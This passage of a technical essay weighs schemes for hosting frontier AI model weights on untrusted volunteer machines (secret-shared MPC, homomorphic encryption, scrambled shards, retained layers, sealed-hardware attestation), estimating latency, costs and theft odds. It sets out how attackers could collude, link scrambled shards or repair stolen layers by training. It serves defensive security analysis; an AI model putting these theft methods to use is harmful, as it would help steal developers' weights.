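Splitting a weight this way doesn't reduce the storage each party needs, because each piece is as long as the numbers the parties compute with. In PUMA, every party stores two 64-bit pieces, or 16 bytes, per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, each of the three parties would need 16 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for an ordinary copy at one byte per weight. If each machine had one consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory, each party would need 500 machines.

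### The bill for one pass

Ma and colleagues estimate the time for one pass over a given network as

$$T = T_{\text{comp}} + \frac{2D}{B} + R \times \text{RTT}$$

where $T_{\text{comp}}$ is computing time, $D$ the data each host sends, $B$ the bandwidth, $R$ the number of rounds and RTT the round trip time. The factor of two counts sending and receiving. For BERT-base reading 128 tokens, computing takes 1.02 seconds and each host sends 0.891 gigabytes. They project 3.36 seconds on a link of 1 gigabyte a second with a 0.5-millisecond round trip, and 9.94 seconds at 400 megabytes a second and 4 milliseconds. The number of rounds follows from either figure:

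$$R = \frac{3.36 - 1.02 - 1.78}{0.0005} \approx 1{,}115 \qquad R = \frac{9.94 - 1.02 - 4.46}{0.004} \approx 1{,}116$$

BERT-base has 12 layers, so this is 93 rounds per layer. The same calculation for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, gives about 2,233 rounds, also 93 per layer.

Both links are far better than what joins two strangers' houses. At 100 megabits a second and 40 milliseconds, BERT-base would need

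$$1.0 + 142.6 + 44.6 \approx 188 \text{ seconds}$$

or about three minutes. If the connection could send and receive at full speed at the same time, the data would take half as long and the whole pass would still take about two minutes. This is for a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and it doesn't write anything.

A text-generating model that caches earlier work processes one new token per pass, so it sends much less data than BERT-base does for 128 tokens, but the steps inside each layer must still run in sequence. If a model with 80 layers also needed 93 rounds per layer, each pass would take 7,440 rounds, and at 40 milliseconds per round the hosts would wait almost five minutes per token for messages to arrive. The round count was measured on BERT and would differ somewhat for another design, but it would have to be far lower to make chat practical, since the eight-node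 chain of ordinary shards was already too slow for chat with only eight hops per token.

Forty milliseconds isn't a harsh assumption either. Tang and colleagues measured almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle on otherwise idle machines. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) uses 70 milliseconds for its wide-area tests.

The second test's minimum of five tokens a second also limits how far apart the hosts can be. It allows 0.2 seconds per pass, or 27 millionths of a second for each of the 7,440 rounds. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the hosts would have to be within three kilometers of each other even if computing took no time. Hosts that close together are unlikely to be independent. Huang and colleagues treat the wide-area network as the normal setting for MPC because it is hard to guarantee that servers in the same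 place, perhaps under one provider, will not collude.

Better protocols will certainly reduce the time, but so far they have barely reduced the number of communication rounds, which matters most over the internet. FuseFSS runs BERT-base in 29 percent less time than SIGMA, the leading earlier system of its kind, when the network adds almost no delay. The formula gives SIGMA about 1,130 rounds, of which FuseFSS saves only about 1 percent. At 40 milliseconds a round trip, generating five tokens a second allows five rounds per pass, or one for every 16 layers of an 80-layer model. Speculative decoding would help, as it does with ordinary shards. Four accepted tokens per pass would cut the waiting from five minutes per token to about 75 seconds.

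### What batching can and cannot hide

Hosts can process many users' requests in the same rounds, just as they process all the numbers in a layer together. Huang and colleagues measure MPC throughput with batches of 128, because the requests then share the time spent on round trips.

How much batching helps depends on the link. If the hosts have a link of 1 gigabyte a second but are still 40 milliseconds apart, one BERT-base request takes about 47 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting on network delay. If data and computing grow in proportion to the batch, 128 requests together take about 400 seconds, or just over 3 seconds each. The hosts' throughput rises about fifteenfold, but each user waits almost seven minutes instead of 47 seconds.

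Batching helps little on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, because most of the 188 seconds goes to sending data, and each request has its own data to send. The average time per request falls only to about 144 seconds, and the whole batch takes more than five hours. Batching could make MPC tolerable for overnight work between well-connected sites, but it doesn't shorten the wait for someone using the model interactively.

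### Where the largest models stand

PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-weight model under MPC. Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, Meta's open model, on three cloud servers, each with a terabyte of memory, joined by a fast network with a 0.1-millisecond round trip. With an eight-token prompt, the first new token took 200 seconds, and producing two took 365. The paper's title rounds this to "five minutes". The output matched the ordinary model's exactly, which was an achievement in 2023 because earlier systems had to replace softmax and other functions with ones that were easier to compute and then retrain the model.

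Speeds have improved a lot since then. Ma and colleagues ran one pass of LLaMA-7B over 64 tokens in 8.9 seconds, using two GPUs and 134 gigabytes of keys prepared in advance. Model size has stalled more recently. According to the audit by Das and colleagues, the largest model run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, but was still 13 billion in 2026. CryptoMoE ran a 16.4-billion-weight model, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of its weights for any one token. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-weight model but encrypted only part of it. The largest public models now have more than a trillion weights.

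Das and colleagues fitted curves to published measurements of four families of system and extrapolated them to larger models. Each row below keeps the conditions of its original experiment, such as PUMA's 20-gigabit local network.

| System and method | Measured, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two hosts and a dealer, preparation excluded | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
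| PUMA: three hosts | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee: two parties, MPC with homomorphic encryption | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, average over 32 requests | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS: one request alone | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

These times are for a single token. An ordinary GPU server takes tens of milliseconds to generate one with a 70-billion-weight model, so secret-shared inference is three to five orders of magnitude slower.

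The projections in the 405-billion column deserve some caution, because they are for a model 31 times the size of the largest anyone has measured. A fitted curve also can't account for a memory limit or a better protocol. When Das and colleagues fitted SIGMA's smaller models and predicted its 13-billion one, they came within 8 percent on time, which is reassuring over that short distance. The rows can't be ranked against each other, because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems had been tested under matching conditions. Even so, a fivefold error in any row would leave that system far too slow for chat.

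The top row is less promising than it looks because of what it leaves out. For 70 billion weights, SIGMA's method would send about 58 gigabytes per token, which takes 77 minutes at 100 megabits a second, however fast the chips are. Each pass would also use up about 1.4 terabytes of keys. Das and colleagues put the delivery of those keys at around 20 minutes on a 9.4-gigabit local network, but it would take 31 hours over a home connection.

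Someone also has to make the keys, and the choice of this dealer affects security. The dealer knows every mask, so a dealer who also obtained one host's messages could unmask what the hosts were hiding. The developer is the obvious candidate because it already knows the weights. This would also give it something like the off switch that the fourth test requires, because the service would stop if the developer stopped sending keys. But hosts can also generate random triples without a dealer, so they could agree to carry on without the developer.

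Secret-shared inference over the public internet would be expensive as well as slow. Huang and colleagues found that the price of MPC depends mainly on data volume when cloud companies charge by the gigabyte. Even at one cent per gigabyte, far below the usual cloud price for outgoing traffic, a 500-word answer that requires 58 gigabytes per token would cost nearly $400.

### More hosts, and hosts who cheat

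One response to the risk that two or three hosts conspire is to use dozens. Zhang and colleagues tested this with image-recognition networks at 100 megabits a second and 40 milliseconds of delay. With 11 hosts, any four of which could pool their pieces and learn nothing, classifying one small picture with VGG16 took 13 minutes, including preparation. With 63 hosts and protection against any 20 conspiring, it took 38 minutes. Protecting against five times as many conspirators therefore took only about three times as long, but running VGG16 is a tiny job compared with running a language model.

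The method gains speed by packing several secrets into one set of pieces, and each added secret lowers the number of colluding hosts it can withstand. Packing 29 values at a time among the 63 hosts cuts the total time to 35 minutes, but four colluding hosts might then be enough to learn something. A network that wants protection against large coalitions has to give up some of that speed.

Computing also grows with the number of hosts. In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) removed network delay by running all the parties on one laptop. A small image classifier that took half a millisecond unprotected took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five.

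Adding hosts also raises the chance that one will drop out. Additive sharing needs every piece, so one failed machine stops the whole computation. Petals could replay a lost node's work on another machine with the same layers, but under additive sharing a replacement can't download the missing piece, since nobody else should have it.

All of this assumes that the hosts are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. A malicious host may send false numbers, which can corrupt the answer or, if the protocol lacks checks, expose information through the way the answer changes. Protocols that withstand this attach tags to the numbers so that the other hosts can catch a false one, which adds substantial work. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four are secure against malicious ones. A network that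 lets anyone connect a machine would need security against malicious hosts, which the projections above don't include.

Misuse is also harder to detect in a system like PUMA, because neither the hosts nor the developer sees the prompt. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient private inference may complicate monitoring, and they suggest controlling who can log in, limiting how much each user can ask, and checking the output when the protocol reveals it. A developer could insist on receiving the answers for checking, which would meet part of the fifth test but reduce the customer's privacy.

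### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption avoids the round trips because one machine does all the computing and sends back a result that only the key holder can read. In the systems that Huang and colleagues compared, the customer holds the key, and the weights stay unencrypted on the server.

A developer could reverse the arrangement by encrypting the weights under its own key and sending only the encrypted version to the nodes. The nodes would return encrypted results, which the developer would decrypt to pick each token. This takes one round trip per token, which is tolerable. Unlike with MPC, the operators could not read the weights even if they all colluded, because none of them would have the key. Of the purely cryptographic options, this one requires the least trust in the operators.

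Encrypted inference requires a lot of computing. Encrypted numbers are far larger than ordinary ones, and each operation adds noise that the machine must regularly reduce with a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping. The method offers only addition and multiplication, so the machine has to replace comparisons and square roots with polynomials. Huang and colleagues found that one matrix multiplication in BERT-base did not fit into their workstation GPU's memory, even with unencrypted weights. Encrypting the weights would add to the computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one.

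Nearly every published figure is for the easier case. In the projection above, a 70-billion-weight model takes four hours per token for one request. Processing 32 requests together lowers the average to 7.6 minutes per token, but each user still waits four hours for each token. Reaching five tokens a second for each user would require a speedup of about 72,000 times. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would take more than thirty years to provide that on their own.

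Algorithms for homomorphic encryption are improving, and researchers have designed specialized processors for it, though Huang and colleagues knew of none on sale. They also expect hardware trends to favor homomorphic encryption over MPC, because computing usually gets faster more quickly than networks do. That seems right, and the argument is even stronger for hosting on strangers' machines, because the distance between cities limits how far network delays can fall. As a long-term cryptographic solution, homomorphic encryption therefore deserves closer attention than MPC.

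### Why pseudonyms cannot promise not to collude

Even a fast MPC protocol would depend on the hosts not combining their shares, which is called the non-collusion assumption. Nobody can guarantee this on a permissionless network, because one person can pose as many hosts.

Suppose an attacker runs a tenth of the hosts, and the network assigns hosts at random to groups of three, each holding the model in PUMA's way. In any one group, the chance that the attacker controls at least two of the three is

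$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

With 100 groups, the attacker has a 94 percent chance of controlling at least two hosts in the same group, which is enough to rebuild the weights. Requiring all three hosts to cooperate lowers the chance to about 10 percent for 100 groups, but it rises to 63 percent for 1,000. The attacker gets another chance each time hosts leave and the network forms new groups. The attacker's assumed one-tenth share of hosts is also arbitrary, because where identities are free, an attacker can raise it as far as the budget for machines allows.

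The protocol also can't detect collusion. Two hosts that have computed everything correctly can copy their files to a third machine at any later time, and tag checks miss this because they only catch false numbers.

Defenders of these networks reply that the hosts need not be anonymous. The network could vet them, bind them by contract, or require a deposit that they would lose for misbehaving. These measures aren't equally good.

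Vetting is the strongest option. If the developer picked three reputable companies in different countries, a thief would have to break into at least two of them. For secrecy alone, this could be better than an ordinary data center of the same quality. But the network would no longer be made up of strangers, and each round would take longer the farther apart the companies are.

Deposits work only if someone can show that a host misbehaved, and private copying leaves no evidence until the model turns up elsewhere. Even then, it may be unclear which hosts pooled their pieces. In Seo and colleagues' system, a program on the Ethereum blockchain holds the customer's payment and releases it once every host has signed that the job is finished. The signatures prove that the hosts completed the work but don't show what they did with their pieces afterward. How large a deposit would have to be to outweigh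 a thief's offer is a question about the economics of these networks.

Enforcing a contract requires a named party to sue and a court that will hear the case. Contracts would probably deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but would do little against a host whose government ordered it to hand over its piece of the weights.

Seo and colleagues have a neater answer that removes the need to trust strangers. In their design, the organizations that own the models also act as computing parties, and the pieces of a model are useless unless every party contributes. A model can therefore leak only if its owner colludes with the others. A frontier developer could likewise keep one piece of every weight on its own guarded server and give the rest to the network. The operators could not rebuild the model from their pieces, even if they all colluded or one person held many identities. But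 the developer's server would have to take part in every round of every request. According to Tang and colleagues, each server in these protocols performs roughly two to three times as many multiplications as running the model unprotected would take. The developer would therefore do more computing on its own secure machine than if it ran the whole model there without the network.

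## Testing cheaper schemes that scramble the shards

Secret sharing takes minutes per token because it hides every weight during every multiplication. A much faster approach lets operators read the shards on their own machines but is meant to keep anyone from assembling a complete set. Splitting the model isn't enough by itself, because one machine that keeps rejoining eventually collects every shard. It can do this over months, since a model in service doesn't change and a shard copied in January still fits one copied in June.

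Suppose the network cuts the model into $S$ shards and runs $R$ replicas, and an attacker controls a share $p$ of the nodes. If the network assigns places at random $T$ times, the chance that the attacker has held every shard at least once is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S$$

where $(1-p)^{RT}$ is the chance of missing one particular shard in every replica, every time. With 20 shards, 10 replicas and 1 percent of the nodes, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of a complete set after 60 assignments.

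### Making old copies useless

Pluralis Research, a company that wants strangers to train large models together and earn money from them, has a scheme meant to stop this. In Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs), the shards change constantly while the model as a whole stays the same. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, describe a routine that runs at every boundary between two neighboring nodes:

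1. The first node generates a random square matrix that has an inverse. Multiplying by the matrix and then by its inverse changes nothing.
2. The first node multiplies the matrix into the last weights of its shard. The second node multiplies the inverse into the first weights of its own.
3. Both nodes discard the matrix and the inverse and keep only the altered weights.
4. Thirty seconds later they do it again with a new matrix, on top of all the earlier ones.

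A tiny model shows the effect. Say the first node's last matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the second node's first matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the activations (3, 1) arrive. The first node computes 3 × (1, 2) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 7) and sends that on. The second node computes 3 × (2, 0) + 7 × (1, 1) = (13, 7). Now the nodes scramble the boundary twice, with

$$T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad T_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

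| | First node's rows | Second node's rows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (13, 7) |
| After $T_1$ | (−2, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, −1), (2, 0) | (13, 7) |
| After $T_1$ and $T_2$ | (−2, −1), (−0.6, −0.8) | (−2.2, −0.6), (0.4, −0.8) | (13, 7) |
| Thief's mixture: original first node, latest second node | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (−2.2, −0.6), (0.4, −0.8) | (−3.8, −7.4) |

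The message between the nodes changes each time, from (3, 7) to (−7, 3) to (−6.6, −3.8), but the output stays the same. The thief's mixture gives nonsense because its two halves are built for different messages.

To repair the mixture, the thief needs the product of $T_1$ and $T_2$. Nothing forces an operator to discard a matrix, so whoever ran the second node during the latest scrambling may have kept $T_2$. But $T_1$ dates from before that operator arrived. The thief can therefore make copies fit if they were taken one step apart, but should not be able to if they were taken further apart. This is why UPMs make a new node wait two steps before it gets a shard.

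Real layers normalize their activations and add their input to their output, and a scrambled input would disrupt both steps. UPMs therefore mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, and give each layer four additional matrices to carry the accumulated scrambling through.

### What the scrambling costs

Long and colleagues scrambled two small open models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, 10,000 times each, equivalent to about three and a half days of service at one scrambling every 30 seconds. At 32-bit precision, the models' perplexity (a score for predicting real text, where lower is better) changed by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors build up until the model is unusable, unless each node scrambles a high-precision copy on disk and reloads its graphics card from that. They estimate that 10,000 scramblings would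 introduce an error of about one part in a million in a 64-bit copy. Errors grow in proportion to the number of scramblings, so a year's worth, about a million, would introduce an error of about one part in ten thousand, which seems tolerable.

The scheme adds 3 percent to time, 0.1 percent to traffic and 10 percent to GPU memory, which are tiny overheads by the standards of cryptography. Long and colleagues acknowledge that all three figures come from simulations on a single machine. The traffic figure also understates the overhead for a chat service, because it compares the matrix with the activations for four texts of 1,024 tokens each, whereas a chat service sends one token per user at a time. In a model the size of GPT-3, the activations for a token are about 12,000 numbers, so the matrix has about 150 million. At four bytes per number, the matrix would take 48 seconds to send over a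 100-megabit connection, which is longer than the 30-second interval.

The two nodes could easily fix that problem by exchanging a short random seed and each computing the same matrix from it. Computing the matrix also takes more work for a large model, because the standard method scales with the cube of the matrix's width, but the network could scramble the shards only every few minutes. The overhead of UPMs is therefore not a serious objection.

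### The odds of holding a complete set

Because copies from neighboring steps still fit, Long and colleagues take the attacker's task to be holding every shard within some run of three consecutive steps. They estimate the chance of that as

$$(T-2)\,(3pR)^S$$

where $3pR$ is roughly the chance of holding one particular shard, in any replica, during three steps, and $T-2$ is the number of such runs. Take 20 shards, 10 replicas and a year of 30-second steps, about 1.05 million of them. An attacker with 1 percent of the nodes then has a chance of about 4 in 100,000. With 3 percent of the nodes, the formula gives 128,000, which is not a probability at all.

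The estimate breaks down because it is a shortcut that works only when $3pR$ is small. The paper's exact version is

$$1-\left(1-\left[1-(1-p)^{3R}\right]^S\right)^{T-2}$$

and gives 2 in a million for an attacker with 1 percent, 14 percent for one with 2 percent, and near certainty for one with 3 percent. Doubling the replicas does about as much harm as doubling the attacker's share. A popular service needs many replicas, so it loses protection as it grows.

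Both formulas are too pessimistic in treating every place as newly assigned at each step. In the proposed network, nodes keep their shards, newcomers wait two steps, and those who have waited longest go first. If these rules work perfectly, an attacker can't use the same machine to pick up a second shard in time, and so has to hold all the shards at once. The last column below assumes this, and that the attacker withdraws every machine and re-enters once a day.

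| Attacker's share of nodes | Replicas | Chance within a year, new places every step | Chance within a year, one re-entry a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 in a million | effectively zero |
| 3% | 10 | near certain | 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 10 | near certain | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | near certain | 4% |
| 3% | 100 | near certain | near certain |

The waiting rule helps greatly with ten replicas but much less with a hundred. If each replica serves a hundred people at once, a hundred replicas serve 10,000, which is modest for a frontier model.

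The product $pR$ is the average number of machines the attacker has for each shard. Three per shard, or 60 machines running at the same time, is enough for a good chance of covering all 20 shards. As with plain sharding, an attacker whose machines receive shards at random needs 72 of them on average to hold a complete set at once. No scrambling schedule can prevent this, because shards held at the same moment always fit together. UPMs defend against a poor attacker who collects shards slowly, but they add almost nothing against one who can rent a few dozen more machines, provided the network is busy enough to give all of those machines work.

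Long and colleagues say that their scheme's security depends on most participants being honest. The table shows that an honest majority is far from enough to keep frontier weights secret, since the scheme can fail even when 97 percent of the nodes are honest.

Two changes would make it harder to assemble the full model, though both have drawbacks. Cutting the model into 40 shards makes a full set much rarer, but even 20 shards add 0.8 seconds of delay per token at 40 milliseconds a hop. The network could also scramble each replica separately, so that shards from different replicas would not fit together. It could then no longer send a request through whichever nodes are free, and a node that failed would have no matching spare.

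### Ways around the odds

These calculations assume that a thief can't work out a missing matrix. Long and colleagues identify one exception. If the same activations cross a boundary at two different times, a thief could compare the two scrambled versions to find the matrix that connects them. Long and colleagues admit that this would bring the thief's cost close to zero, but they consider it impractical because the same data is very unlikely to recur and the network could detect a node that faked its activations.

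That defense is reasonable for training, where the data is vast and the weights keep changing. It is much weaker for a public chat service, where inputs can repeat without a node faking anything. Anyone can send the same text on two different days, and services commonly start every conversation with the same instructions.

The weights themselves cause a similar problem, which the probability formula leaves out. An operator who holds the same shard in March and again in May has two versions of the same weights that differ only in their scrambling. In the small example, the first node's original rows and its latest rows together determine the combined effect of $T_1$ and $T_2$. The attacker then doesn't need all the shards at once. They only need to have held each pair of neighboring shards together at some point, because they can link the pairs through the shards they share.

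If that is right, with 10 replicas and one re-entry a day, an attacker with 1 percent of the nodes has about an even chance of collecting a full set within a year, compared with effectively zero in the table above. An attacker with 3 percent has a 98 percent chance within 100 days. This follows from the scheme's algebra, not from an experiment. Shuffling the units inside each shard as well might help by making two copies harder to compare, but shuffling has a poor record.

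### Repairing mismatched shards by training

A thief with a full set of mismatched shards can also try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. They scrambled every boundary between layers, assembled a model from layers copied at different times, and trained it on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. At the start of training, the model's perplexity was above 60,000, about the same as that of a model with random weights.

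Reaching a perplexity of 20, close to the original model's 19, took at least 60 percent of the compute needed to train to that level from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80 percent. These figures are high but fall short of the company's goal. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, promised that extracting a model would take more compute than training it.

How far this applies to a frontier model depends partly on who is trying to steal it. RAND reported a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and sixty percent of that is about $47 million. Long and colleagues argue that even a tenth of the training cost, or about $8 million, would probably stop individuals and coalitions of participants. Many companies could pay either sum, and state attackers could pay many times more. Newer models cost more to train, which would make theft harder for everyone except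 states.

The percentage may also shrink as models grow. The experiment made every layer a separate shard, but an 80-layer frontier model split across 20 nodes would keep four consecutive layers intact in each shard, leaving only 19 boundaries to repair. If that model had a trillion weights and were as wide as GPT-3, the missing matrices would contain about 2.9 billion numbers, or 0.3 percent of the model, compared with about 5 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment also retrained the whole stitched model. A thief who froze the stolen layers and trained only the missing matrices might need far less compute, but might not, because finding the right rotation by trial and error can be hard even when there are few numbers to find.

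UPMs also assume that the code and training data are public. A thief of a frontier model would have neither, which makes retraining harder. But frontier developers train their models further, at length, in reasoning and tool use, and perplexity on web text hardly measures those skills. If those skills survive in the stolen shards, the thief gets them for much less than the developer paid.

A successful attack shows the most a thief would have to spend. The 60 percent figure comes from a straightforward attack on a small model, so a developer should not treat it as a minimum.

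### The record of similar schemes

No one seems to have published an attack on UPMs, or a reply to them, so far. This is weak reassurance because the scheme is new and protects no valuable model. Older schemes that also disguise weights with algebra that takes little compute provide better evidence. Das and colleagues, in their audit of private inference, note that such split and shuffling schemes "have suffered severe attacks".

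Some schemes make MPC tens of times faster by revealing shuffled activations to the customer's computer. It then computes softmax, and other steps that are slow under MPC, directly on the unencrypted values. The shuffling is supposed to keep the customer from working out the server's weights, because a list of 100 numbers has about $10^{157}$ possible orders, too many for anyone to guess the right one.

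In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, without having to guess the shuffle. The attacks took roughly 33,000 and 50,000 queries. They estimated the cost at under a dollar per model at commercial rates. The copies worked poorly at first, but at most six minutes of further training fixed that.

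| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen copy after brief training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Both models are far smaller than a frontier model, and Li and colleagues say that the recovered weights get less accurate as models grow. But the number of queries needed rises only in proportion to the width of the widest layer, so it won't protect a large model by itself.

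Another family of schemes comes from research on running secret models on customers' own devices. A small sealed area of the chip keeps the secrets and does the light work, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy multiplications on disguised weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why these disguises are always weak. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the matrix very well, but the sealed area would have to remove the effect of those numbers from each result. That takes as much work as the original multiplication, which defeats the purpose of using the GPU. Designers therefore use disguises that take less work to remove, such as reordering the columns, rescaling them, or changing a small fraction of the entries.

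Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes all disguise weights using special cases of one formula. They built a single attack on the general form, which works even if the sealed area keeps changing its keys. Against earlier defenses, the attack used less than 1 percent of the original training data to produce copies that performed nearly as well as the protected models, which had up to 1.5 billion weights.

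The attack also needed the public original of each protected model as a guide, which the attacker had because the protected models were all fine-tuned versions of public ones. A frontier developer's secret model has no public original, so this result only partly applies to frontier weights.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, did not need one. They attacked a scheme that locks each layer by secretly reordering its weights and protects the order with random noise. Generating new noise for every request would be too slow, so the sealed area mixes it from a small set prepared in advance. They recovered one layer's secrets from a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes, and found that the attack scales to models with 405 billion. Reusing the prepared noise is the same mistake as reusing a Beaver triple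 in MPC, and the designers made it for the same reason, to save work.

Fixes in this field have not lasted long. ArrowCloak, a scheme published in 2025, added another mask to counter an earlier attack called ArrowMatch. By August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) had broken ArrowCloak through a regularity in that mask, and the general attack by Zhou and colleagues broke it again a month later.

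None of these attacks would work unchanged on UPMs. Reordering and rescaling leave each column of the weights recognizable, while a random rotation blends all the columns together. Zhou and colleagues found that adding some such blending reduced their attack's success to about what a thief could achieve by querying the model from outside, but they tested it only against the original attack and don't claim that it is secure in general. UPMs also avoid the extra work of undoing thorough scrambling, because the next node's weights already contain the inverse.

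In each case, the designers argued that one disguised view reveals nothing useful, and the attackers combined many views of the same fixed secret. That pattern carries over to a UPM network, which gives its operators a new view of the same weights every 30 seconds. Long and colleagues also leave out side channels (leaks through things like timing or shared memory), a large omission when the operator owns the machine.

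### Keeping some layers at home

A developer could run a few layers on its own guarded servers and send the rest to the network. An attacker then couldn't collect every layer, however many times it rejoined the network. The developer would save less money, but with 72 of 80 layers on the network, it would still offload 90 percent of the computing.

If the layers it keeps are in the middle of the chain, the nodes on either side see all of their inputs and outputs. In a trillion-weight model as wide as GPT-3, each of 80 layers has about 12.5 billion weights, and each token carries about 12,000 numbers across a boundary. At 300 tokens a second, an hour of traffic contains as many numbers as a layer has weights. That doesn't prove that anyone could reconstruct the layer, but the traffic would be excellent data for training a substitute.

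The developer would do better to keep the first few and last few layers. Operators would then see the activations leaving the first layers and entering the last ones, but not the prompts or answers. To learn what the kept layers do, a thief would have to act as a customer and match prompts and answers to the activations passing through the network. This also fits how a chain already works, since every token has to return to the start anyway. The developer would handle each prompt and answer on its own machines, so it could run its usual filters and cut off the network at any time. Sharding with kept layers is therefore better than MPC or UPMs alone for stopping the service and detecting misuse.

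Older evidence on partly protected models is discouraging. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) attacked ShadowNet, which puts disguised weights outside the sealed area, and used public models to recover the positions of more than 95 percent of an image model's filters. Saini and colleagues fault the early designs, which put only the most sensitive layers in the sealed area, for protecting the model incompletely.

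A thief of a frontier model would have no related public model to copy from, but would have 90 percent of the actual model, which is better. The strength of the defense depends on how much compute it takes to train the missing layers when all the others are correct. Long and colleagues describe the thief's cost in a case like this as some fraction of the cost of full training, but they don't measure it. If the fraction is close to one, keeping layers back is an excellent defense. It is probably much lower, because the stolen layers already contain most of what the developer paid to train.

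A developer could test this before taking any risk by giving one of its own teams the 72 layers and a customer's access to the finished model, then measuring what it costs the team to match that model's performance. The test would have to favor the team, since a real thief would have years and could use methods not yet invented. Replacing the layers the developer kept would not help after a theft, because the thief's substitutes only have to work with the stolen layers.

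## Checking sealed hardware in the operator's hands

Scrambling the shards or keeping a few layers at home still leaves most of a model's weights readable on operators' machines. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), the sealed areas of a chip that Chutes uses to hide prompts, are meant to hide all the weights with little slowdown. Chip makers designed TEEs mainly to protect a customer's data from a cloud company's software and other tenants. In a decentralized network, TEEs must also protect the weights from the operator, who owns the machine and can open the case.

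### How the key reaches the weights

A developer could hand its weights to a node like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the node. The operator can copy the file freely, since it is useless without the key.
2. The node starts a sealed virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. As the virtual machine loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code.
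3. The virtual machine asks the developer's key server for a challenge, a random number that works only once, so the operator can't replay an old answer.
4. The processor signs a certificate, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint, the challenge and a fresh public key from the virtual machine. The signature traces back to a secret inside the chip, which the manufacturer vouches for. The GPU signs its own certificate.
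5. The key server checks the signatures, makes sure the manufacturers haven't revoked the certificates, and compares the fingerprint with the code the developer approved. For the GPU, it uses reference values that NVIDIA supplies, a step that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

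The approved code can include the developer's misuse filters, which the operator can't remove without changing the fingerprint. It can also be set to stop working unless the key server renews its permission every few hours. If the seal holds, the developer would have an off switch and a way to detect misuse, as the fourth and fifth tests of a hosting scheme require.

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside sealed hardware, published an open standard for this exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. It protects weights, while most earlier products protect prompts. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public demo is much weaker evidence because it runs the key server and the node in one ordinary program, with synthetic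 certificates and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in its test suite cover the protocol's logic but not the GPU's cryptographic verification. The standard also provides no way to distinguish a genuine signing key from one that an attacker has extracted from a chip, and OPAQUE acknowledges that such physical attacks are real.

Attestation has limits even when no keys have been extracted. It proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is free of bugs, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system. It also doesn't show where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could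 check a genuine server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. In weight hosting, that data would be the model's decryption key, so a developer should test any key-release system against this attack before using it.

### Which machines qualify

A node needs a server processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, both of which seal a whole virtual machine, and a GPU that supports NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of sealed machines, puts the minimum at NVIDIA's H100, a data-center chip, so the older A100 doesn't qualify. Gaming cards, including all seven in Parallax's test, don't qualify either. NVIDIA's attestation requires data-center parts and doesn't cover consumer cards of the current Blackwell generation, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026).

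Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or protect the direct links between H100s. Blackwell data-center chips do both. The H100 in their study cost about $30,000, so the hobbyists who make up much of a volunteer network will rarely own suitable hardware.

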